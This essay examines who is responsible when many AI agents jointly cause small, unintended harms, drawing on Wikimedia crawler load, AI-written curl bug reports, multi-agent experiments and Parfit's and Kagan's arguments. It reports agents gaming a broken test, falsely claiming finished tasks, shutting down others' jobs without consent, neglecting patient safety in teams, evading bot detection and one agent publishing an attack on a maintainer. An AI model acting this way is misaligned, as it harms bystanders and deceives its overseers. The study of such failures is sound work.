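# Who is responsible for diffuse harms that many agents cause without intent

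## What is a diffuse harm, and why is it hard to blame anyone for it?

A diffuse harm consists of many small effects spread over many victims, many contributors or both. For example, millions of drivers each add a little pollution to the air that millions of people breathe. A phone company that overcharges a million customers by one cent also does diffuse harm, but in that case it is easy to identify who is responsible. Blame is harder to assign when there are many contributors. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, gives the examples of plastic bags, bottled water and bluefin tuna. One person's use of these has a negligible effect and may harm nobody, but use by millions of people does harm. AI agents, which people can launch by the thousand, are a newer source of such harms.

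Few contributors to a diffuse harm want it to happen. Many are indifferent agents, meaning people, firms or AI systems that pursue a goal and give no weight to the harm they do to others in the process. A commuter driving late to work is usually indifferent to the harm caused by the car's fumes. An AI agent that looks for cheap flights is also indifferent if nothing in its training or instructions makes it consider harm to others.

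People can be at fault for harm they didn't intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages is at fault, even though the driver didn't mean to hit anyone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of blame, which requires that the person caused the harm and did so through a faulty act. Legal systems recognise intentional fault, but also recklessness (knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk of harm) and negligence (failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk). Lack of intent rules out only intentional fault. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace AI agents to the people who deployed them, calls a harm unintentional when the person who deployed the agent did not seek it, and leaves open whether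 that person is responsible.

### Four senses of responsibility

People use the word "responsible" to mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: role, causation, liability and mental capacity.

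Diffuse harms call for a slightly different set of meanings of "responsible". A person may have caused all or part of a harm, deserve blame for it (culpability), have a legal obligation to answer for it, usually by paying (legal liability), or have a duty to prevent or repair it. Often a person is responsible in one of these ways but not another. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but deserves no blame. An employer commonly has to pay for the damage a careless employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A town council has a duty to grit icy roads even though it didn't cause the ice.

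Blame is the most demanding of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences (or at least the ability to consider them), and freedom to act otherwise. A person can be liable without meeting all three. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may designate someone to answer for a harm because they have the money to pay or are in a position to explain what happened. So even a sound argument that no contributor deserves blame doesn't settle who should pay or who should stop the harm.

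### Four structures of harm

Small acts can add up to a large harm in several ways, and the excuses each contributor can give depend on how the acts add up. Spiekermann distinguishes harms that build up gradually from harms that occur at a tipping point, and two other structures also matter.

In a gradual build-up, each contribution adds a little to the damage. Walkers who cut across a lawn wear it down to mud, but no single walk killed the grass.

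In a triggering case, harm jumps once a certain number of people have acted. Suppose an office circuit can carry nine electric heaters. Someone switches on a tenth and the whole floor goes dark. The last person seems to have done all the damage, although each heater draws the same current and unplugging any one beforehand would have kept the lights on.

A harm is overdetermined when enough people act that it would have happened even if any one of them had not acted. If two drivers park across the same fire gate, for example, either car alone would have kept the fire engine out. In Derek Parfit's version, the best known in philosophy, two snipers fire at the same instant and each bullet is enough to kill. A small change can turn a triggering case into an overdetermined one. If eleven people in the office had switched on their heaters together, each could truthfully say that the power would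 have failed anyway.

Acts that are harmless alone can also cause harm in combination. One tenant pours bleach down a shared drain, a neighbour pours in an acidic descaler, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Both acts were needed to produce the gas, but there is no obvious way to divide the harm between them, whereas the wear on a lawn could be divided by counting each person's footsteps.

### Who stands behind an AI agent

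Different people usually make the parts of an AI agent. The central part is a model, a program that a company has trained on large amounts of data to produce text or other output. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the finished system around it. OpenAI, for example, makes both GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components.

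A developer turns a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, default settings and a loop in which to act. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) includes planning over many steps and self-correction in its definition of an agentic system. In outline, the scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model returns a next step, such as fetching a web page. The scaffold carries out the step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or a limit stops the loop. How often an agent repeats a task can therefore depend on a scaffold setting that the model's maker may never have seen.

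| Role | Who it is | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trains and supplies the model | How the model tends to behave, and who may use it |
| Scaffold developer | The person or firm that builds and distributes the scaffold | Tools, memory, default settings, the loop |
| Operator | The person or firm that sets an agent to work | The agent's goal, permissions and limits |
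| User | The person who gives the agent tasks or relies on its results | Their own requests |
| Third party | Someone the agent affects who had no part in building, running or using it | Only their own defences |

One firm or person may hold several of these roles. Someone who runs an agent for their own errands is both operator and user, but when a bank offers an agent to its customers, the bank is the operator and the customers are the users. Other writers define the roles differently. Chocron and colleagues use "operator" for whoever both builds and deploys the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the European Union's AI Act as distinguishing model providers, system providers and deployers. These correspond loosely to the first three rows of the table.

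The table also omits outsiders who write tools and add-on skills, which agents increasingly rely on. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act counts these toolmakers as neither model providers nor system providers. The relevant knowledge is also split between parties. The model provider has the most technical expertise but cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has put the model into a particular agent with particular tools. The deployer knows the setting but often lacks the technical information.

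*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, making the user responsible for the output however much the agent did by itself. Such terms may settle responsibility between a company and its customer, but they cannot by themselves settle what either owes to a third party who never agreed to them.

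### The timetable example

In an invented case, the timetable example, volunteers run a free public transport timetable service, and 50,000 operators each run one agent that keeps checking it. Each agent costs the service 4 cents a day, or $14.60 a year, and together they cost it $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year. None of the operators means the volunteers any harm.

One scaffold, A, runs 30,000 of the agents, and its default settings make them check far more often than they need to. These agents account for $1,200 of the daily cost. The other 20,000 use different software and account for the remaining $800.

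The timetable example is plausible. Chocron and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms an outside service whose provider can see the traffic but not the account behind it. The main difference is that no single agent in the timetable example overwhelms anything.

The same facts can fit two structures, depending on which harm the volunteers complain about. The financial harm builds up gradually, since each agent adds 4 cents. But suppose 40,000 agents are enough to crash the service. With 50,000 running, the crash is overdetermined, because it would still happen if any one operator withdrew.

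Different senses of responsibility can apply to different parties here too. Each operator has caused a small harm, but it is unclear whether any of them deserves blame for it. The developer of scaffold A could reduce the load from thousands of agents by changing one default. That is some reason to give the developer a duty to prevent the harm, even before anyone settles who is to blame.

### The problem of many hands

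The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. An outcome can be plainly bad while each person who contributed to it has a plausible excuse. Thompson was writing about government, where many officials shape each decision. People commonly respond by holding either those at the top of the hierarchy or the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

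He later conceded that this approach has limits. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which deals with oil spills, bank failures and the attacks of September 11, 2001, Thompson argues that we can blame individuals far more often than people suppose. But even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the disaster may be larger than the sum of their faults. Official inquiries sometimes don't blame individuals at all. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks wrote in its report that its aim had "not been to assign individual blame", and one of its chairs later admitted that a list of names would have torn the commission apart.

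In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her argument that many hands is the first of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting the software industry own its products while disclaiming liability for them. The classic example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Each might not have been fatal without the others, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

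Thompson's officials work in one government and the makers of the Therac-25 worked on one machine, so in principle somebody could reorganise the work. Thompson proposes appointing overseers to find and correct faults in the organisation's structure. Diffuse harms by AI agents are even harder to deal with in this respect, because the 50,000 operators in the timetable example belong to no common organisation and don't know one another. The problem of many hands arises in this example both in the chain of companies behind each agent and among the many agents.

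Not everyone accepts that responsibility falls short in such cases. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers have drawn this conclusion too quickly because of the methods they use. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives a psychological reason for doubt, arguing that people tend to treat blame as a fixed quantity, so that finding one guilty party makes the others look less guilty. But blame need not work that way. If two assassins independently shoot the mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. Similarly, an operator who points at scaffold A may be right that it is at fault and still be no less to blame.

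Whether responsibility falls short depends on how good the excuses are. An operator in the timetable example has five to choose from.

People who contribute to a diffuse harm can say that their share was tiny, and most people would ignore a sum like four cents a day. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* describes how, as the number of contributors grows, each contribution becomes smaller and harder to single out, until people no longer feel fully accountable for theirs.

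Each operator can say, "It would have happened anyway." If one operator had never started an agent, the volunteers would still have faced a daily cost of $1,999.96. The excuse is therefore true of the crash, but false of the 4 cents that operator added. Thompson objects that if the excuse clears one contributor, it clears them all, and then nobody is responsible.

"I did not mean it." This is true of every operator in the example, and leaves recklessness and negligence to consider.

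*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* grants that a person who did not know, and could not have known, that an act would do harm is plausibly not to blame for the result. In Thompson's view, ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, and an official can be to blame without having foreseen the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, ignorance may not excuse an operator who never looked at how often the agent checks the timetable.

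Some people might blame the AI itself. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a part in the death, but it intends nothing. The comparison fits less well for an AI agent that chooses its own next step. Some philosophers hold that such machines create a "responsibility gap", in which no human had enough control to deserve the blame.

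## Do groups of AI agents cause harm that nobody intended?

The timetable example is invented, but charities and volunteers already face similar burdens. The best first-hand accounts come from Wikimedia, whose servers handle heavy automated traffic, and from curl, a small software project that receives more security reports than its team can comfortably handle. In experiments, groups of AI agents often do worse than a single agent, even when nobody has told them to cause harm. The total harm is unknown.

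### Crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

The Wikimedia Foundation is the charity behind Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, a free library of 144 million images, videos and other files. Companies that train AI models collect data with crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by three of the Foundation's staff (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), reports that the bandwidth used to download multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers collecting images for AI models.

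The cost of serving crawlers depends on which pages they fetch. When many people read the same article, a data centre near them keeps a copy, which is cheap to serve. Crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests go to a core data centre, which costs more. Mueller and colleagues found that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

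The crawlers also used up some of the spare capacity that normally lets the Foundation absorb surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. The gradual build-up had become a triggering case, in which the viewers' added traffic set off the slowdown.

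The Foundation didn't say who ran the crawlers, as heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* pointed out. *Mining the commons* describes a handful of wealthy firms turning volunteers' work into proprietary models worth billions, so at least some operators were seeking gain. They were probably indifferent to the load, since nobody profits from slowing Wikipedia down. But some may have been more than thoughtless. According to heise online, the Foundation later discovered that some visits it had counted as human came from bots designed to get past its detection systems, and someone who disguises a crawler presumably expects the site to object.

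Crawler operators may have an excuse for some of their image traffic, but not for the rest of their crawling. A member of the team behind *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, objected that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of Commons files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the images had no considerate way to get them. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk or through its paid service.

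AI agents have since added to the load from ordinary crawlers. In October 2026 the Foundation said that agents operated by OpenAI had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching Wikimedia's database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the Foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to an outage in May. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old. Some of the agents wrote notes about their tasks on a public notepad, but the Foundation found no evidence that agents used the notes to coordinate, according to InternetUA's 2026 summary of the statement.

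If the Foundation is right, one company ran all of these agents, which makes the case more like the phone company that overcharges a million customers than the timetable example.

### Bug reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data. Its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else, but only a small team maintains it. Until the end of January 2026 the project paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws. During 2025 many people used AI to write reports of flaws that didn't exist. The project then ended the bounty, and its notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, said that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. These contributors wanted money, and some acted in bad faith.

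After the bounty ended, reports fell at first, but by April they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Junk reports had almost disappeared. About 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as many as before AI-written reports became common. In a weekly email of May 18, 2026, Stenberg mentioned receiving 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as used to arrive in two months. He told etn.se, in *New problem*, that better tools were the main reason for the change. In a later post, he wrote that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months.

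Many of these reports are useful. One from a researcher at Anthropic, who used the company's new scanning tool, led the team to fix one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. But somebody has to check each claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix and publish a warning. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes working on reports almost every day, on top of a 50-hour working week, and worrying about the rest of the team. By October, according to Stenberg, the main maintainers all felt overloaded, and the project began handling minor flaws in public so that others could share the work.

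The team also tried refusing all security reports throughout July. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to work they had neglected. Stenberg is also on the security teams of other projects that didn't pause, and the flow of reports to those projects hardly slowed. This suggests that the relief came from the pause rather than a quiet summer. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the pause, which might have encouraged worried companies to buy a support contract, but none did.

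Some of the people who now write to curl want credit, some want to make software safer, and some may give no thought to the team's workload. A single accurate report may well do more good than harm, and the team would have welcomed it in a quieter year. Blame is therefore harder to assign here than in the timetable example, where the agents of scaffold A check far more often than anyone needs.

### One agent and one victim

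In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI coding agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh didn't know who was running the agent, but the attack came from a single agent and would not have happened without it. Anyone who finds the operator can ask what instructions the agent had and whether anyone was supervising it.

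Even if Stenberg learned who sent every report, he could not say whose report overloaded the curl team. Most of the reports were accurate, and the team would have been about as busy if any one of them had not been sent.

Victims of a diffuse harm may not notice where it comes from. Shambaugh could read the attack, but Wikimedia's staff only learned how much of their expensive traffic came from bots because they happened to be moving their systems.

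### Problems that no agent takes on

Cases from the field can't easily show whether agents behave worse because they are in a group, so researchers compare the same model working alone and in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and the cost limit.

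Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task, or from a single agent, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

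To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the agents' transcripts for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The sepsis gap averaged 24 points across all the models, but it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that people in a group do less about a problem because others could deal with it. The agents had mostly kept to their assigned parts of the program, which was reasonable for each of them but left no agent looking after the whole program. The same behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

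Telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help on the sepsis task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a single safety lead, an agent with the power to change any part of the program. It worked for nearly every model in both tasks. An organisation that runs a team of agents can appoint such a lead, but nobody can appoint one for the 50,000 operators in the timetable example.

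### Agents that share a resource

The operators in the timetable example are strangers with separate goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to their situation than the previous study. It simulated groups of people who each send an agent to use a shared resource. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, from a budget of 100 million. The study compared one agent serving everybody with a separate agent for each person, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

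| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of completed changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
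| Friends sharing a food order or booking | How often the group honours one person's special request | About twice as often | About half as often |

The failures had several causes. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually produced more value overall, so the group sometimes benefited from actions that harmed the person whose job was shut down.

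Timing was the main problem with the shared food orders and bookings. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but often hadn't received it by the time it paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule. Whoever runs the ordering platform can add this rule, and the agents don't need a leader for it to work.

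The people whose agents took part in this study bore most of the losses, so they had some reason to want the group to do better and might pay for a coordinator. In the timetable example, the volunteers are harmed and the operators lose nothing, so the operators have less reason to fix the problem.

### Agents that copy one another

Harmful behaviour can also spread from one agent to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. They were instructed not to rig the code to pass, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

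Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated anyway.

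In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in these networks cheated on it. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

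Some agents cheated without a planted example. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it and had no earlier work to look at. A harmless-looking line in a scaffold could have a similar effect on every agent that runs on it, even though its developer never wanted any agent to cheat.

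In a less controlled study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Agents passed unsafe practices to one another, got stuck in loops and used up resources without limit. They sometimes reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Because the researchers were looking for failures, and people started most of the agents' actions, the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

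The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that by default wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. This schedule is a real counterpart to the default settings of scaffold A.

### From simulations to deployed agents

These experiments are good evidence that a group can behave worse than its members would alone. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the conflict into each task. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no program could meet at the same time, Paliskara and colleagues made resources scarce, and Vaid used a broken test. How often deployed agents meet such conflicts is unknown.

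Results also differed a lot between models within each study, so a figure such as 94% is not a reliable estimate for agents in general. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and about four-fifths of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Groups that mix models and scaffolds may behave differently again.

The simulations also don't capture all of the timetable problem. Its agents do harm just by doing the same thing in large numbers, as the crawlers do to Wikimedia, even if they don't talk to one another, copy one another or shirk a shared task. The field cases are better evidence for that kind of harm than the experiments.

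### Forecasts and missing measurements

Most forecasts predict the amount of activity, not the harm it does. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write over 20% of the changes to public code on GitHub by the end of 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026), in its draft annual plan, calls the rise in bot traffic a lasting shift. In April Stenberg predicted that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but the project had already published about 67 by mid-October. It published about 18 by early May, 27 more through a late-summer release, and 22 with the October release.

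None of these numbers measures harm. A rise in published vulnerabilities means more work for curl's team but also more flaws fixed for its users, and an estimate of net harm would have to count both.

Wikimedia's staff give shares of traffic, and Stenberg gives numbers of reports and hours of work, but neither gives a financial cost for the automated part. Even with both costs, nobody could calculate a total without knowing how many other sites and projects have similar burdens. Stenberg informally polled other open-source developers, and people from more than 25 projects said they were seeing the same flood of reports, but the poll recorded no amounts.

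The most useful missing figure may be each contributor's share of the load. In the timetable example, 60% of the cost comes from scaffold A. Wikimedia's published figures don't show whether a few companies or thousands of small operators cause most of its crawler traffic, and disguised bots make this harder to determine.

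## Can an act be wrong if it makes no noticeable difference?

An operator in the timetable example costs the volunteers 4 cents a day. If that operator stopped, nobody at the timetable service would notice, and no traveller would see a page load faster. The excuses "my share was tiny" and "it would have happened anyway" both rely on this lack of a noticeable difference. Philosophers have debated whether these excuses work since the 1970s, mostly using invented cases that leave out the complications of real ones.

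### Parfit's two cases

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the two best-known cases. In Harmless Torturers, a machine gives a victim electric shocks, and a thousand torturers each turn its dial up one notch. The victim can't feel the difference made by a single notch, but a thousand notches take the victim from no pain to agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have felt just as bad without their turn of the dial.

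In Drops of Water, ten thousand men in a desert are suffering from thirst. Ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which he can't feel, but all the pints together would end the men's suffering. Someone who keeps their pint fails to help rather than doing harm, but has the same excuse as the torturers. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes two ways to answer this excuse: argue that the single act does make a difference, or accept that it makes none and look for a different reason against the act.

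Real examples are often easier to judge than these. Spiekermann points out that one passenger's flight from London to New York emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide, which does tens of dollars of damage. A short drive does far less, but a year of driving adds up, so a driver can't escape criticism by considering one drive at a time. The torturers are harder to criticise because each acts only once. Operators are more like drivers. One check of the timetable costs a small fraction of a cent, but one agent's checks cost $14.60 over a year.

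Jonathan Glover proposed a simple answer in 1975, the principle of divisibility. If it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm and is wrong to that extent. Spiekermann finds Glover's argument for the principle weak, because Glover only points out how unwelcome the alternative is.

Dividing an outcome into equal shares can also lead to bad choices. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses an example of Parfit's in which five people save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. Each person's equal share is five lives, so the fifth person would seem right to join the other four rather than save one stranger elsewhere, even though joining them saves no additional lives. Glover's wording may avoid this problem, since it covers only acts that are necessary for the difference. But then it also excludes overdetermined harms, such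 as the crash in the timetable example.

### Four propositions that cannot all be true

Spiekermann explains the puzzle as a conflict between four propositions that each seem plausible. "Impact" here means a physical quantity such as voltage, not the harm it does.

- Direct Act Consequences: whether an act is wrong depends only on the consequences of that act, holding everyone else's acts fixed.
- Experienced Harm: an act is wrong only if its consequences include harm that somebody experiences, or at least a risk of such harm.
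- No Stepwise Harm: in some situations, people cause experienced harm if they all contribute and none if nobody does. Each contribution adds to the impact, but no single contribution ever changes what the victim experiences.
- Contribution is Wrong: any act that adds to the impact is wrong.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Pick any torturer. By No Stepwise Harm, this torturer's turn of the dial raises the voltage but leaves the victim feeling the same.
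2. By Direct Act Consequences, the only thing that matters is the difference between the victim's state with this turn and without it, while the other torturers' acts stay as they are.
3. That difference includes no experienced harm, so by Experienced Harm the turn is not wrong.
4. The turn raised the voltage, so by Contribution is Wrong it is wrong.

Spiekermann argues that No Stepwise Harm is possible when taken by itself, because "feels the same as" doesn't carry over from step to step. Every setting can feel the same as the one before even though the last feels different from the first. Similarly, a row of colour patches can run from green to orange even though nobody can tell any patch from its neighbour.

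### Which proposition to give up

Rejecting "Contribution is Wrong" would mean accepting that no torturer does anything wrong, which few people can believe. But Spiekermann thinks the proposition has exceptions. Suppose a river is flooding a valley and nothing can change the amount of water coming down. Someone on the bank who pours in another pint adds to the flood but doesn't seem to do wrong.

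Other philosophers reject Experienced Harm. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette 1987) starts from the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which may have done many people slight harm that they could not perceive. On this approach, victims can use theory and instruments, as well as their senses, to detect harm. Someone who can't feel one more notch could still measure it with a voltmeter.

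Kagan doubts that this works for pain, because it's hard to see how pain could get worse without feeling worse. Spiekermann worries instead that if 999 torturers have already turned the dial, the last turn would show on the voltmeter too but seems to make no difference that matters.

Financial harm is a much easier case than pain. The phone company that overcharges its customers by a cent harms them even if none of them notices. The volunteers' bill is the same kind of harm, so it doesn't raise the puzzle about experience. The puzzle would arise if the agents also slowed the website down, since each might add a delay too short for any traveller to notice while 50,000 of them together made the site maddening to use.

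In 1984, Parfit gave up Direct Act Consequences and held that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. He withdrew this appeal to joint effects in *What We Together Do* (1988).

Spiekermann also revises Direct Act Consequences, but differently. Suppose the victim never feels one extra notch but always feels two. Any two torturers then form what Spiekermann calls a minimal perceptible subset, a group just large enough for its members' acts together to make a difference the victim can feel. Turning the dial is wrong if there is some chance that the others in such a group will all turn theirs, and some chance that none of them will. A torturer therefore has to consider what the others might do, instead of treating their choices as settled. But if the other 999 have already acted, their choices are settled, and Spiekermann accepts that the last turn is permissible.

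This solution fits operators fairly well, since they rarely know how many others will run agents. But it relies on an unusual idea of consequences, in which one person's act can count as harmful because of what it would do if other people's acts changed too. Spiekermann calls the solution a sketch, and it doesn't establish how much expected harm to count against each torturer. An operator would need such an amount to judge whether a useful agent is worth the harm it does to others.

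### Kagan's argument from expected harm

Kagan gives up No Stepwise Harm instead, and offers a way to calculate the amount of harm. He defends consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of acts make them right or wrong. His argument relies on expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of causing $100 of damage is an expected harm of $10.

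His main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 only when 25 have sold. The argument has five premises, in which T is the number of sales that triggers an order.

1. For some number T, every T sales lead the butcher to order T more chickens.
2. A customer doesn't know how close the day's sales are to a multiple of T, so the chance that one purchase makes the difference is 1 in T.
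3. If it does make the difference, T more chickens suffer. The expected harm is therefore 1/T × T, or one chicken's suffering.
4. A factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the customer gains by eating it.
5. People should not do things whose expected harm is greater than their expected benefit.

The customer therefore should not buy the chicken, and doesn't need to know T to decide this. A larger T makes each purchase less likely to have an effect but makes any effect proportionally larger, so T cancels out.

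Kagan points out that if exactly 25 people buy a chicken, all 25 make a difference, not just the 25th, because the butcher would not have ordered another crate if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy one, nobody makes a difference, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. A customer's chance of making a difference is therefore the chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25.

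The second premise holds only for customers who don't know the relevant numbers. Kagan imagines a customer who learns from a reliable source that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The expected harm of one more purchase is then zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to that purchase, side effects aside.

### One agent's part in an outage

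The same method applies to the timetable example if the service can fail. Suppose an outage would cost travellers $1,000,000 and starts when the number of agents reaches some limit. The limit is unknown but equally likely to be any number from 40,001 to 60,000. With 50,000 agents running, any one of them makes the difference only if the limit is exactly 50,000. The chance of that is 1 in 20,000, so each agent's expected harm is $1,000,000 ÷ 20,000, or $50.

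The answer changes completely if the operator knows more.

| What the operator knows about the limit, with 50,000 agents running | Chance that one agent is decisive | Expected harm of that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any number from 40,001 to 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $50 |
| Exactly 40,000 | None | $0 |
| Exactly 50,000 | Certain | $1,000,000 |
| Above 80,000 | None | $0 |

In the first row, the $50 is five times an average share of the risk. Half of the possible limits are 50,000 or lower, so the chance of an outage is one half and the total expected harm is $500,000, or $10 for each of the 50,000 agents. This average is lower than $50 because it includes the first 40,000 agents, which could not have caused an outage by themselves. All the risk comes from the last 10,000, and $500,000 divided among them is $50 each.

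An operator deciding whether to run an agent should use the $50 figure, because it measures how much that decision adds to the risk. But $50 would be a poor amount to charge each operator, because all 50,000 together would pay $2.5 million for an outage that costs $1 million and may never happen.

### When operators know there is room to spare

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that, given what people usually know, the expected harm is far smaller than Kagan supposes. In the paper's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering those 5,000 extra shirts. But a purchase triggers them only if it brings sales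 to exactly 18,001, and there is almost no chance of that, so one purchase has almost no expected effect on how many shirts Richard prints.

Budolfson thinks meat supply chains work similarly. Wholesalers can sell surplus meat for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by what they can afford to feed. These buffers absorb small changes in demand, so a shopper can be fairly confident that one purchase won't matter.

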